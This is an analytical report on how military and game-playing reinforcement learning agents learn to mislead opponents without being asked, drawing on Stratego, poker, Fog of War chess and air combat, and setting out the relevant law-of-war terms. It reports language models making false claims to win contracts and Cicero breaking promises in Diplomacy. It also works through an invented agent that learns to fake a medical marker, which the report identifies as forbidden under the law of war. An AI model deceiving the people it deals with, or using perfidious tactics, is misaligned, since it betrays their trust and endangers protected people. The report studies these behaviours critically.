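# Detecting and constraining deceptive tactics that military reinforcement learning agents discover on their own

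## The agents, the tactics and the legal terms

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error: it acts, receives a score, and adjusts to score better next time. Armed forces and their suppliers use this method to develop agents, which are programs that choose their own actions, for flying fighter aircraft, playing the enemy in training and searching for plans. When each side knows facts that the other doesn't, these agents can learn to mislead an opponent even though no developer asked for it. The law of war permits most deception of an enemy but forbids some, and an agent scored on winning gets the same score for a win whether its deception was lawful or not.

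A clear case of such a tactic comes from the board game Stratego. Two players each set out 40 pieces in secret, then take turns moving them, and whoever captures the other's flag wins. Players can see where the opposing pieces stand but not which pieces they are. When two pieces meet, both players see them and the weaker one comes off the board. The 10 is the strongest piece, but the otherwise weak Spy beats it if the Spy attacks first. In April 2022 DeepNash, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, played 50 ranked matches against expert humans on an online platform and won 42 of them. In one match it chased the opponent's 8 with an unidentified piece. The chase made the piece look very much like a 10, so the opponent lured it next to the Spy and attacked with the Spy. The piece was a Scout, which ranks only 2, and the opponent lost the Spy.

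DeepNash learned entirely from games against itself, with no human games to copy. Its training signal combined the reward from the game with a term that held each new version close to an earlier one. Neither part measured what the opponent thought. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) presents the episode as an illustration and does not count how often such episodes occurred. It also cautions that words like "bluffing" describe how a human observer would naturally read the moves.

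### How such an agent learns

At each step the agent receives an observation, which for an aircraft might hold its own speed and fuel and whatever its radar has picked up. It then takes an action, such as a turn or a missile launch, and receives a reward, a number that the developers have tied to what they want. The policy is the learned rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes, nowadays usually a neural network. Pierron and Lahire (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, give the standard formulation, in which training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

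r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on, while γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a win worth 1 that arrives after 100 steps counts for about 0.37 at the start. An untrained policy acts roughly at random. Over a very large number of repetitions, training makes the actions that led to high totals more likely, but the procedure does not record why an action worked.

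An agent's reward can be very simple. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained an agent to play Generals.io, an online game in which players command armies on a grid and see only their own squares and the ones next to them. The basic reward is +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Since a game lasts hundreds of steps, they added smaller rewards for holding more land, troops and castles than the opponent.

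In self-play the agent improves by playing against copies of itself. The opponent improves exactly as fast as the agent, so developers need not build ever harder opponents by hand. For a long time this worked much better in chess and Go, where both players see everything, than in games with a lot of hidden information (facts that one side knows and the other does not). Stratego, one such game, allows more than 10³³ arrangements of pieces. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, have largely overcome this difficulty. Their program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, and its training cost a few thousand dollars. They list military conflict among the real settings with hidden information, and conclude that practical AI is now feasible for many such problems, provided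 someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, take their first definition of a wargame from the American joint planning manual, which describes it as a representation of conflict or competition "in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". A wargame can be as simple as a map with counters. A combat simulation is a computer model that calculates movement, detection and damage from stated rules, and it can run without human participants. Reinforcement learning needs the simulation because people can't play millions of battles on a tabletop.

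### Where armed forces use learned agents

Military AI agents have advanced furthest in air combat. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, a 2020 contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA, a reinforcement-learning agent decisively beat a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons instructor course in simulated close-range fights. AI agents have since flown real aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that one was flying a modified F-16 at a Florida air base, with a human pilot aboard who can take back control by flipping a switch. A few weeks later, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that another test aircraft had made 27 autonomous intercepts of airborne targets over eight flights, using data from an infrared sensor. DARPA's announcement leaves out how its agent learned, so it is better evidence of progress in AI piloting than of what reinforcement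 learning contributed.

The German company Helsing (2025) says it trained its agent Centaur through self-play reinforcement learning. In 2025 Centaur manoeuvred a Gripen E fighter against another Gripen and gave fire commands to the pilot. Saab, the Swedish company that builds the Gripen, has also flown its own agents for about two years. According to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026), a Saab manager told journalists in October 2026 that these agents were ready for operational deployment and were waiting only on the Swedish customer's ability to absorb them, which might take "months, or single digits of years". Saab was describing its own product, and the agents are not yet in service. Saab's new computing centre can run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time the older equipment took to run it 1,200 times.

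The Gripen trials with Centaur took place beyond visual range, where pilots fight with radar and missiles because they are too far apart to see each other's aircraft. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI systems by September 2026 routinely flew mock dogfights within sight of each other, and combat beyond visual range was the American programme's next step. Deception starts to be useful at these longer distances because each side works from partial sensor data, whereas two aircraft in a close dogfight have comparatively little to hide from each other. Pierron and Lahire note that the shift to such distances made superior information as important as superior flying.

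Other uses are less advanced. In *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2023) set out a Brazilian plan for an agent that human pilots could train against in a simulator. They expected self-play to produce air combat tactics "never seen before", so surprise is sometimes what developers want. Black and Darken see a similar appeal in planning aids. They argue that decades of experience have ingrained habits in how staff officers think about an enemy's options, and that agents with their own goals might not share those habits. Their own system was still in development in 2024. They also describe Chinese work, including AlphaWar, an AI-based wargaming simulation modeled on a program for the video game StarCraft II, and Mozi, a joint operations platform that China had begun to use in training and that can also train AI agents.

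In cyber defence, *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) tested how much decoys in a simulated computer network delayed an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. People designed these decoys to deceive the agent, whereas this report concerns deception that agents discover themselves. Because the study dates from 2021 and used an abstract simulator, it does not show what network defenders use in 2026.

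### What counts as misleading

In ordinary speech, to deceive someone is to *intend* that they believe something false. This definition is hard to apply to a policy network, because nobody knows how to find an intention in one, or whether it has any. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), defines deception by its effects instead. A sender emits a signal, a receiver forms a belief and acts sensibly on it, and the sender benefits. But the survey's formal definition compares the receiver's belief with the *sender's* belief, even when the receiver is right about the world. For a combat agent, this seems to raise a similar difficulty, because it requires finding a belief in the network. It is simpler to compare the receiver's belief with the facts, which a simulator records.

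So the working definition is this: an agent misleads when its behaviour reliably moves an observer's estimate away from the truth and the agent gains by it. The observer may be a person, a radar's classification software or another agent. An estimate is just the probability that the observer gives to each possibility. To put invented numbers on the Stratego match, suppose the opponent gave the unknown piece a 20% chance of being a Scout before the chase and 3% after it. The truth was "Scout", so the estimate moved the wrong way, and DeepNash gained a Spy. "Reliably" means that the same behaviour has the same effect over many games in which the piece really is a Scout. One confused opponent is not enough. (How to obtain such estimates from a trained agent's opponents is a technical problem of its own.)

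An agent can gain by keeping an observer ignorant, in which case the observer's estimate may not change. An enemy who doesn't spot a camouflaged gun, for example, keeps believing what they believed before. The definition still covers this case if "away from the truth" means further from the truth than the observer's estimate would have been had the agent pursued the same goal openly. Experiments in this area commonly use such an honest agent as the baseline.

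Military thought has long divided deception into showing the false and hiding the true. The strategists Bell and Whaley, who defined deception neutrally as "the distortion of perceived reality", held that these are the only two ways to bring it about. In 1944 a US Army unit showed the false by using inflatable tanks and recorded engine noise to simulate divisions that were somewhere else. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates hiding the true with a commander who must conceal the purpose of troop movements. Such a commander might take a road that leads equally well to three towns. Real operations tend to mix the two methods. The commander in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023) hides the true destination by marching towards a fake one.

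DeepNash's play included both showing the false and hiding the real. The Scout's chase was an example of the first. In another match, DeepNash could have taken an enemy 6 with its own 9 but gave that move no weight. Perolat and colleagues think this was probably because the capture would have revealed the 9.

### Undirected and designed deception

Liu and colleagues work in a research field called deceptive reinforcement learning, and the name invites a misunderstanding. In that field, misleading an observer is part of the objective that the developers write down. The general form is a weighted sum,

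(1 − ω) · r + ω · d

where r is the ordinary reward, d is a measure of how badly the observer is misled, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the deception matters. Optimising this sum directly works only as well as the developers' model of the observer, so Liu and colleagues took less direct routes. One of their agents considers, at each step, only those moves that bring it closer to its real goal, and among these picks the one that leaves an observer most uncertain between the real goal and several bogus ones. They tried their agents on 69 people, who had to guess the destination in a path-planning task. The participants did worse than with an honest agent, although the truth became clearer as the path went on. Lewis and Miller keep reward and deceptiveness as two separate objectives. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022), with funding from Australia's Department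 of Defence, gave its agents an explicit bonus for deceiving other players about their roles.

All of this is designed deception, meaning misleading behaviour that the developers rewarded, scripted or asked for. Undirected deception can still occur when ω is zero. The agent misleads an opponent only because doing so helped it to win, with no instruction or reward for misleading. DeepNash is one example. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) describes two more, small poker programs that used quite different learning methods and both bluffed, though nobody had taught either one to. In practice, a reviewer can find and question the line of code or requirement behind designed deception, but has only the behaviour to examine when the deception is undirected.

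Some cases are hard to classify. Straka and Schmid's agent feints and sidesteps when armies close on each other, though its reward contains nothing about misleading anyone. But before self-play began, the agent spent three hours learning to predict the moves of strong human players from 16,320 recorded games. Strong human players feint, so the agent may have copied some of its tactics. Straka and Schmid also report movements that even the top players do not make, which suggests that at least some of the tactics came from self-play. When training includes human examples, it is harder to establish that nobody asked for a tactic.

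Deceiving an enemy is also different from deceiving one's own side. Commanders may well welcome an agent's feint at a hostile aircraft. But an agent that behaves well under test and differently in the field, or reports a target as destroyed when it isn't, has misled the people responsible for it. Much of the literature on AI deception, including the survey by Chen and colleagues, is about that danger to users and overseers. This report covers only deception of an adversary.

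### The legal terms

Every bluff within the rules of Stratego is fair, but war has protected people and protected signs, so this report uses four terms from law and military practice. A ruse of war is deception of an enemy that the law permits, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Perfidy is inviting an enemy to believe that the law of war entitles them to protection or obliges them to give it, with intent to betray that belief. The law forbids killing, injuring or capturing anyone by this means. Improper use of emblems is displaying a protective sign, such as the red cross, without the right to do so, for example on an armed vehicle approaching a checkpoint. It is unlawful even if no attack follows. Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when and how its members may use force, and they are often stricter than the law.

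## Why training to win teaches an agent to mislead

Misleading play like DeepNash's chase with the Scout also turns up in a much simpler game with only three cards, where a reader can work out the reason for it by hand.

### Kuhn poker

The mathematician Harold Kuhn devised this game in 1950 as a version of poker that he could solve completely. Two players each put one chip into the pot and draw a card from a pack of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The first player either bets another chip or passes. After a bet, the second player can call (match it) or fold (give up the pot). After a pass, the second player can also pass, which ends the betting, or bet, in which case the first player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card takes the pot. A player wins or loses 2 chips when someone calls a bet, and 1 chip otherwise.

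Some of the choices are obvious. Calling with a 1 can't win, and folding a 3 throws away a certain win. A first player with a 2 has no reason to open with a bet, since a 1 will fold and a 3 will call. Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* gives every equilibrium for the remaining choices, meaning every pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The first player has one equilibrium strategy for each value of a parameter *a* between 0 and 1/3, while the second player has only one.

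| Card | First player's opening | First player, facing a bet after passing | Second player, after a pass | Second player, facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bets with probability a | folds | bets with probability 1/3 | folds |
| 2 | passes | calls with probability a + 1/3 | passes | calls with probability 1/3 |
| 3 | bets with probability 3a | calls | bets | calls |

Betting with a 1 is a bluff. The first player bets the 3 exactly three times as often so that a second player who holds the 2 loses the same amount on average by calling or folding. When the second player holds the 2, the first player is equally likely to have the 1 or the 3. After a bet, the chance that it is the 1 falls to a/(a + 3a), or one quarter. Calling wins 2 chips a quarter of the time and loses 2 the rest of the time, for an average loss of 1 chip, which is also what folding loses. If the first player bluffed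 more often than this, the second player should always call with a 2, and if less often, always fold.

If the first player bets every 3 and never bluffs, an opponent who notices will fold every 2, and betting a 3 earns 1 chip whatever the opponent holds. If the opponent instead calls with a third of their 2s, the same bet earns 4/3 chips on average against a 2 and 1 chip against a 1, or 7/6 overall. Bluffing with a 1 loses 1 chip on average, the same as passing with it, but it gives the opponent a reason to call with some 2s, and those calls raise the average winnings from betting a 3.

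The first player can avoid bluffing without losing more on average, but only by setting a to 0, which means never opening with a bet, even with the 3, and hoping that the opponent will bet. Kuhn calls passing with a 3 "underbidding". It hides a strong hand, whereas bluffing fakes one. A first player who does neither loses at least 1/9 of a chip per hand to an opponent who responds well, as Kuhn's table of payoffs shows. Going first is a disadvantage in this game, so the first player loses even in equilibrium, but only 1/18. The second player cannot underbid, because a pass at that point ends the hand, so giving up bluffing turns an average gain of 1/18 into an average loss of at least 1/18.

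A procedure that finds good strategies is enough to produce bluffing, even in a player with no wish to deceive, and reinforcement learning can be such a procedure. Strategies are usually measured by exploitability, the average amount a perfectly adapted opponent would win if the two sides took turns going first, which is zero at an equilibrium. *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026), a suite of games with hidden information released in October, still uses Kuhn poker to check learning algorithms and gives random play an exploitability of about 0.46 chips. From the figures above, an agent that never bluffs when it goes second has an exploitability of at least 1/18, or about 0.06, so any training method that gets below that has produced an agent that bluffs.

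General-purpose reinforcement learning does well by this measure in much larger games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared it with methods designed specially for hidden information, across 7,000 training runs. The five games included a form of Liar's Dice, in which players make claims about dice that the opponent can't see. The specialised methods did not outperform the general ones. The update rule at the centre of the paper has three terms, none of which explicitly includes the opponent's beliefs: one raises expected reward, one holds the policy near a reference policy, and one limits the size of each step.

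But the second and third terms do matter. Without them, self-play often cycles between strategies. Billingham's *Bluffing and exploitation* describes such a cycle in a simpler three-card game where only one player may bet. If that player always bluffs with the worst card, the opponent starts calling. The bluffs then lose money, so the player stops bluffing. The opponent goes back to folding, which makes bluffing profitable again. An agent in this cycle might bluff constantly at one stage of training and hardly at all at another.

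### When misleading pays

Bluffing in Kuhn poker depends on features that many military situations share, the most basic being hidden information. *Application and Value of Deception* uses a small air-strike game to show that perfectly rational players will deceive each other when one side doesn't know the whole situation. A defender splits three units between two targets and may leave one unit uncamouflaged. An attacker then looks and picks a target. The defender can hide two units at target A and display the third at target B, so that the attacker avoids B and flies into the stronger defence. The paper also notes that even when nothing is hidden, a player can set a trap for an opponent who looks only a few moves ahead, as people used to do against early chess computers.

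Deception also works only if the opponent reacts to what it sees. A displayed unit has no effect on an attacker who chooses by tossing a coin, and in some versions of Hespanha's game tossing a coin is the attacker's best policy. This happens when the defender fully controls what the attacker sees, and it can happen even when the attacker's sensors sometimes detect camouflaged units, provided that one displayed unit is easier to spot than two hidden ones. The defender can then mix display and concealment so that the attacker's observations are useless. If a deceiver fakes a signal often enough, the opponent therefore has no reason to react to it, and faking it no longer helps.

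How often a player deceives also depends on what the deception sacrifices. Hespanha's trick requires the defender to split the units two and one. If two units protect a target poorly, the split gives up a lot of protection, and the defender uses the trick less. A bluff in Kuhn poker puts the bet at risk, and in Kuhn's solution neither player bluffs once the bet reaches twice the ante, the chip that each player puts in at the start. Suppose the second player holds the 1 and the first player always passes at the start. Even if the first player folds every 2, a bluff loses half the bet on average, whereas giving up loses the ante. These losses are equal when the bet is twice the ante, so bluffing gains nothing at that size or above.

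When one side's gain is the other's loss, a rational opponent ignores messages that take no resources to send, because a liar and an honest sender would send the same ones. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) starts from this earlier result and studies signals that do take resources. An attacker divides a force between two places, and the defender gets an imperfect indication of where the larger part has gone. Troops sent on a feint are missing from the real attack, so the indication still carries information and the defender still reacts to it. If the indication is vague, the attacker always sends a minority of the force on the feint. If it is precise, the attacker feints only some of the time, but then uses more than half the force to do so.

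Their main historical example is the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy to keep German attention on Calais, and nineteen German divisions stayed near there after the Normandy landings had begun. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) analyzes the same episode and finds that even lies that take no resources to send can work if some opponents are not fully rational. A fake therefore has to take few enough resources to be worth sending, and something has to keep the opponent believing it.

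### Opponents who learn from past play

When an opponent learns from a deceiver's past behavior, the deceiver can use that record to keep the opponent believing something false. Learning from an opponent's record is still usually a good idea. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent that reads the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. Against a set of weak Kuhn poker players, it won about 0.38 betting units per hand, while an agent that treated every hand as new and trained only against versions of itself won about 0.03.

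*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, July 2026) works out, in theory, how much a player can gain by deceiving an opponent over many rounds. The opponent is a "count-based learner", whose behaviour depends only on how often the deceiver has used each action so far. The main example is a learner that picks whatever would have scored best against all of the deceiver's past actions. That is the right choice if the deceiver's actions come from fixed probabilities, and the deceiver profits because they don't.

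The paper measures the profit from deception against an honest player, defined as one who announces fixed odds for each action and keeps to them. The "deception bonus" is the total payoff of the best possible sequence of actions minus that of the best honest player. By this standard the equilibrium bluffs in Kuhn poker are not deceptive, because a player could announce the odds and lose nothing. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021), by contrast, finds elements of deceptive behaviour in the same equilibrium. Both views seem defensible. When the first player bluffs, a second player holding the 2 lowers their estimate of the probability of the true card from 50% to 25%, so the bluff is misleading in the sense used here. Over many hands, though, that player correctly expects one bet in four to be a bluff. Ahmadi and colleagues are looking for a stronger effect, in which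 the opponent's expectations are systematically wrong.

One of their examples shows that this takes little cunning. In each round the deceiver plays a or b, and the learner tries to match the choice, winning 1 for a match and losing 1 for a miss. The learner can also sit the round out for a tiny reward. An honest player can do no better than break even on average. The deceiver alternates between b and a, starting with b. The learner sits out when both have been played equally often. When b is one ahead, the learner bets on b just as the deceiver switches to a. The deceiver wins about every second round and never loses one.

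The bonus in this game grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In other games, raising a single payoff can make the bonus as large as one likes. The bonus is zero when the learner has one action that is best whatever happens. Sometimes the deceiver must accept a poor result now to get a good one later, so an agent looking only one round ahead would miss most of the gain. In one constructed game with five actions, the deceiver must play 12,901 rounds to get any payoff.

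Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus in games with random payoffs, running 500 trials for each setting. The average bonus was much larger when one side's gain was the other's loss, which is the case closest to combat, and in those games it increased with the number of available actions. They also proved that finding even a roughly optimal sequence against their main learner is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works for every game. This protects a defender only to a limited extent, because exact solutions are practical when there are few actions or the opponent has a short memory. A better learner would help more, and earlier work cited in the paper identifies learning rules that leave a deceiver no bonus. Ahmadi and colleagues calculated their deceivers' strategies directly, so their results show that the bonus exists but not how readily a reinforcement-learning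 agent would find it.

### The checkpoint example

This example and its numbers are invented. An agent controls an armed vehicle that has to get past an enemy checkpoint. It can drive up unmarked or display a medical marker it has no right to use. It gets through 30% of the time unmarked and 95% of the time with the marker, because the defender obeys the law and doesn't fire on ambulances. The developers give the agent a reward of 1 for getting through and 0 otherwise.

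This case meets all the conditions for an agent to benefit from deception. The defender can't see what is inside the vehicle, reacts to the marker, and faces an opponent who needs only some paint to fake it. The marker still influences the defender because most vehicles that show it are real ambulances and the law forbids attacking ambulances, even though the argument about free messages implies that a defender should ignore a sign anyone can paint.

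At first the agent tries both actions about equally often. Its average reward approaches 0.95 with the marker and 0.30 without, a difference of 0.65. In the update rule that Rudolph and colleagues discuss, leaving out the pull towards a reference policy, this difference goes straight into the odds of showing the marker:

new odds = old odds × e^(0.65η)

Here η is the step size and e is about 2.718. With η at 1, the probability of showing the marker rises from 50% to 66% after one update and to 96% after five. Pulling the agent towards a reference policy that favours neither action would keep the probability below 100%, but the agent would still prefer the marker. The calculation uses only the two success rates, so the result would be the same if the second action were taking a better road instead of showing the marker. Unless the developers penalise or block the marker, the agent will learn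 to use it.

So far the defender has not changed. Suppose now that the defender learns afterwards which markers were false, and that the penalty is 60 for letting a false ambulance through and 40 for firing on a real one. If a share f of marked vehicles is false, the average penalty per vehicle is 60f for holding fire and 40(1 − f) for firing. A defender who only minimised this penalty would start firing once f went above 40%. With six genuine ambulances on the road, four false ones bring the share to exactly 40%. A fifth raises it to about 45%, and the defender would then fire, because the average penalty is about 27 for holding fire and 22 for firing.

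The law of war forbids attacking genuine ambulances, however many false ones have come before, so it does not let a defender decide this way. A law-abiding defender would need another response, such as stopping marked vehicles at a distance and checking them.

A defender who did decide by weighing the expected losses would leave everyone worse off, except possibly the attacker. Suppose the defender's fire always stops a vehicle and the attacker has plenty of vehicles to send. In equilibrium there are four false markers for every six genuine ones, and the defender fires on about 68% of all marked vehicles. A marked vehicle then gets through about 30% of the time, no better than an unmarked one, so the attacker loses its advantage, but about four of every six genuine ambulances come under fire. The two sides might also never reach equilibrium and instead repeat the cycle from Billingham's card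 game, with the defender trusting markers again whenever the false ones stop and the attacker then resuming the abuse.

The simulated defender determines whether an agent encounters any of this in training. If the defender always holds fire, the advantage of 0.65 never shrinks. A defender who adapts makes false markers less useful, but this may only teach the agent to use them less often. Against a defender who fires only when more than 40% of past markers were false, an agent that plans ahead can send two false ambulances for every three genuine ones and keep the full advantage each time. Developers therefore can't rely on a realistic opponent to eliminate the tactic in training.

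## Judging the evidence from games with hidden information

If training to win teaches agents to mislead, then the agents that now beat the best human players at games with hidden information should be misleading their opponents. Ideally, researchers would test this by counting, over many games, how often an agent's behaviour moved its opponent's estimate away from the truth, but almost none have. Most papers describe a few hand-picked games, and some report only a win rate, so readers have to infer that the agent bluffs from the fact that good players of the game do.

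### Stratego

DeepNash, the 2022 program with the chasing Scout, learned by a method called regularised Nash dynamics, which keeps self-play from going round in circles as it did in Billingham's card game. Perolat and colleagues explain it with matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one of them wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. An opponent can exploit any habit, so at equilibrium both choose heads half the time. The method gets there by repeating three steps:

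1. Pick a reference policy for each player and change the rewards, so that players pay a charge for choosing an action more often than their reference policy does. The charge goes to the opponent.
2. Let both players learn in the changed game until their policies settle.
3. Make the settled policies the new reference policies and start again.

In the paper's example, the first reference policies choose heads 99.9% of the time. After one round, the player who wants a match chooses heads about 90% of the time and the other player about 26%. These figures are 47% and 39% after a second round, and 48% and 50% after a third. DeepNash ran a version of these steps with a neural network over about 5.5 billion games of Stratego.

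Perolat and colleagues illustrate DeepNash's bluffing with three situations from matches against people. One is the Scout's chase. In another, DeepNash moved its unidentified 10 in a way that made it look weak, and the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. In the third, a Scout approached the enemy's 10 as a Spy would, which a few moves later allowed DeepNash's 7 to capture a 5. The researchers inferred the opponents' beliefs from their moves. That seems reasonable for the player who attacked a 10 with an 8, though nobody asked the players what they believed. The examples show that DeepNash's bluffs can work, but three chosen examples can't show how often opponents saw through them.

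Axios' *Two new AI systems beat humans at complex games* (2022) went further, reporting that DeepNash won "sometimes by bluffing and deceiving". The three examples don't establish this, because a bluff can gain a piece without deciding the match.

The 42 wins in 50 matches are also weaker evidence than they look. Sokota and colleagues point out that most players had left that online platform by April 2022, and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program or that its strategy was fixed. They therefore had no reason to look for habits in its play. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it beat it. DeepMind has since told Sokota and colleagues that the code no longer works, so DeepNash can no longer be run for thousands of games to count its bluffs.

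Ataraxos is the current standard. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, November 2025; revised 2026) first described it. One network arranges the pieces at the start, and a second chooses moves and predicts who will win. Both learned from 163 million games of self-play. A third, the belief network, then learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see, which was possible because the true pieces are on record in self-play games.

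During a match Ataraxos adds a search. Before each move it draws possible arrangements of the enemy's pieces from the belief network. It plays the candidate moves forward from these arrangements, up to 40 turns deep, with the move network acting for both sides. Finally it averages the predicted results and shifts its policy towards the moves that did best. The belief network estimates what the opponent has, and no part of the system estimates what the opponent thinks Ataraxos has. Any misleading play must therefore come indirectly, from moves that happened to win more often. (A belief network could also serve to measure how badly an opponent is misled, but Sokota and colleagues do not report using theirs that way.)

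Ataraxos lost only one of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, which is much stronger evidence of skill than DeepNash's record. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned $100 for each win. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, while Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

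The paper's only evidence on bluffing itself, though, is the impressions of people who played against Ataraxos or watched it play. They found its pieces harder to identify from their movements than a human player's. They also thought it used some bluffs less often than people do, and used others that people consider far too risky. These expert opinions suggest that Ataraxos did not simply arrive at human habits, but they are not based on counts.

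Barrage Stratego, a variant with 8 pieces a side, provides stronger evidence that the agent bluffs, because good play there calls for more bluffing and more pretended weakness. Without its search, Ataraxos beat the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world over 50 games each. With the search, it played another 50 games against Niemeijer, the top-ranked player, winning 31, losing 14 and drawing 5. Niemeijer had 100 games to notice and exploit an opponent that never bluffed. It is hard to see how an agent that played openly could have kept winning. However, this argument infers bluffing from wins, and it depends on the players being right about what Barrage requires.

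Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos can be inspected, because its code and the records of its 20 games against Niemeijer are public. Somebody could therefore do the counting.

### Generals.io and Fog of War chess

Straka and Schmid's 2025 agent feinted, but it had first learned from human games and may have copied the feints. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) removed that complication by training a new agent from random play, with no human games and with rewards only for the final result. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder, and it beat the player whom the community considers the best ever by 189 games to 67.

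The paper mentions feints only when describing the game, in which an advance on one flank "can mask a real attack elsewhere", and reports none by the agent. This leaves a gap, because the new agent had no human teachers, while the reported feints come from an agent that did. The new agent very probably does feint, given how well it plays against people who do. That is again an inference from winning, but checking the public replays would settle the question.

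Straka and colleagues measured how well the agent keeps track of things it can't see by examining attention, the weights that determine which parts of the board the network draws on. After the two armies had met but before the enemy's base was visible, one component of the network put its greatest weight on the correct 3×3 block of squares in 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. This result concerns what the agent can infer about its opponent, and they do not report whether an opponent's feint could shift that weight to the wrong place.

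Fog of War chess is chess in which players see only their own pieces and the squares these can move to, and win by capturing the opponent's king. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) built Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked human 16–4. They state outright that it bluffs and give one example from a sample of 10,000 self-play games. White's bishop captures on a square that White knows is defended. Black could recapture with the queen, but can't see whether White's queen is in position to take back. White's queen isn't in position, but Black has to allow for the possibility that it is, so White doesn't lose the bishop.

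A second episode, from the match against the human champion, is closer to hiding the truth. Obscuro was losing when it sent its queen on a long route around the board to attack the enemy king, leaving its own king undefended. The champion could easily have stopped the attack, or struck first, if the queen had been visible, but Obscuro won the game.

Both examples are clear, but Obscuro did not learn to play through reinforcement learning. At every move it lists the positions consistent with what it has observed, samples some of them, and calculates an approximate equilibrium, using an ordinary chess engine to score the positions its search reaches. Its bluffs therefore show that the reasoning from Kuhn poker holds in a vastly larger game, but they are weaker evidence of what training produces. They are also hard to classify as either undirected or designed deception. Zhang and Sandholm gave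 no reward for misleading anyone, but they did change the search so that it could find bluffs that benefit the program many moves later, which their previous program missed.

### Language models that compete for contracts

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) did measure deception, but in a different kind of agent. In each of its 50 invented scenarios, two language models compete for a contract. Each has a private profile listing its real skills, costs and delivery time. In one scenario, the client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs $6,500, so neither can honestly claim to meet both requirements. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only what the bidders say, and an auditor, who compares every statement with the private profile. Two people checked a sample of 50 sessions and mostly agreed with the auditor.

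After a session, the bidder reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. The models' weights did not change, so this is not reinforcement learning in the sense used here. The ranges below cover six models that had no explicit permission to deceive.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns that contain a false claim | 36–64% | 48–78% |
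| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously under competition and is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rival strategies cannot displace, but their results support a weaker claim. The models made false claims in at least 84% of sessions before any agent rewrote its instructions, so competition increased an existing tendency. Each agent rewrote its instructions only once, which is far too little to show stability. In the runs that compare "neutral" rewriting with rewriting towards honesty or deception, all the agents had permission to deceive from the start.

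It is also unclear how much the lying helped. When the model Kimi-K2 debated against Qwen3, it won 80% of contracts without permission to deceive and 66% with it, although permission raised the share of its turns with false claims from 36% to 62%. The win rates are also puzzling because the client was told to choose one of the two bidders, yet before rewriting, no model in either seat won more than 12% of the single-round contests. The study is decent evidence that language models readily misstate facts in a sales contest, but it provides little evidence about whether rewarding them for winning causes this.

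### Cicero and its promises

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players play European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then submit their moves at the same time, and they can break their promises. In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that plans moves and uses a language model to write messages that fit the plan. In an online league it scored more than twice the human average.

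Meta described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" and said that it would "never intentionally backstab", according to an Agence France-Presse report in the Taipei Times. Peter Park and colleagues examined the game records and disagreed. Their 2023 survey, *AI Deception* (not the later survey of the same name by Chen and colleagues), describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, promised to protect England while conspiring with Germany to attack it. In another game, Cicero played Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. Meta did not contest these findings, but replied that Cicero was "purely a research project", trained only to play Diplomacy, and that it had no plans to use the work in its products.

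That answer doesn't settle whether Cicero is honest, partly because the word "intentionally" is hard to apply here. Cicero writes its messages to fit its current plan, so a promise can match the plan when Cicero sends it and be broken later because the plan has changed. Park and colleagues reject this explanation for the game with England, where they call Cicero's betrayal premeditated. But they too relied on selected messages, which can refute a claim that Cicero never betrays anyone but can't show how often it does.

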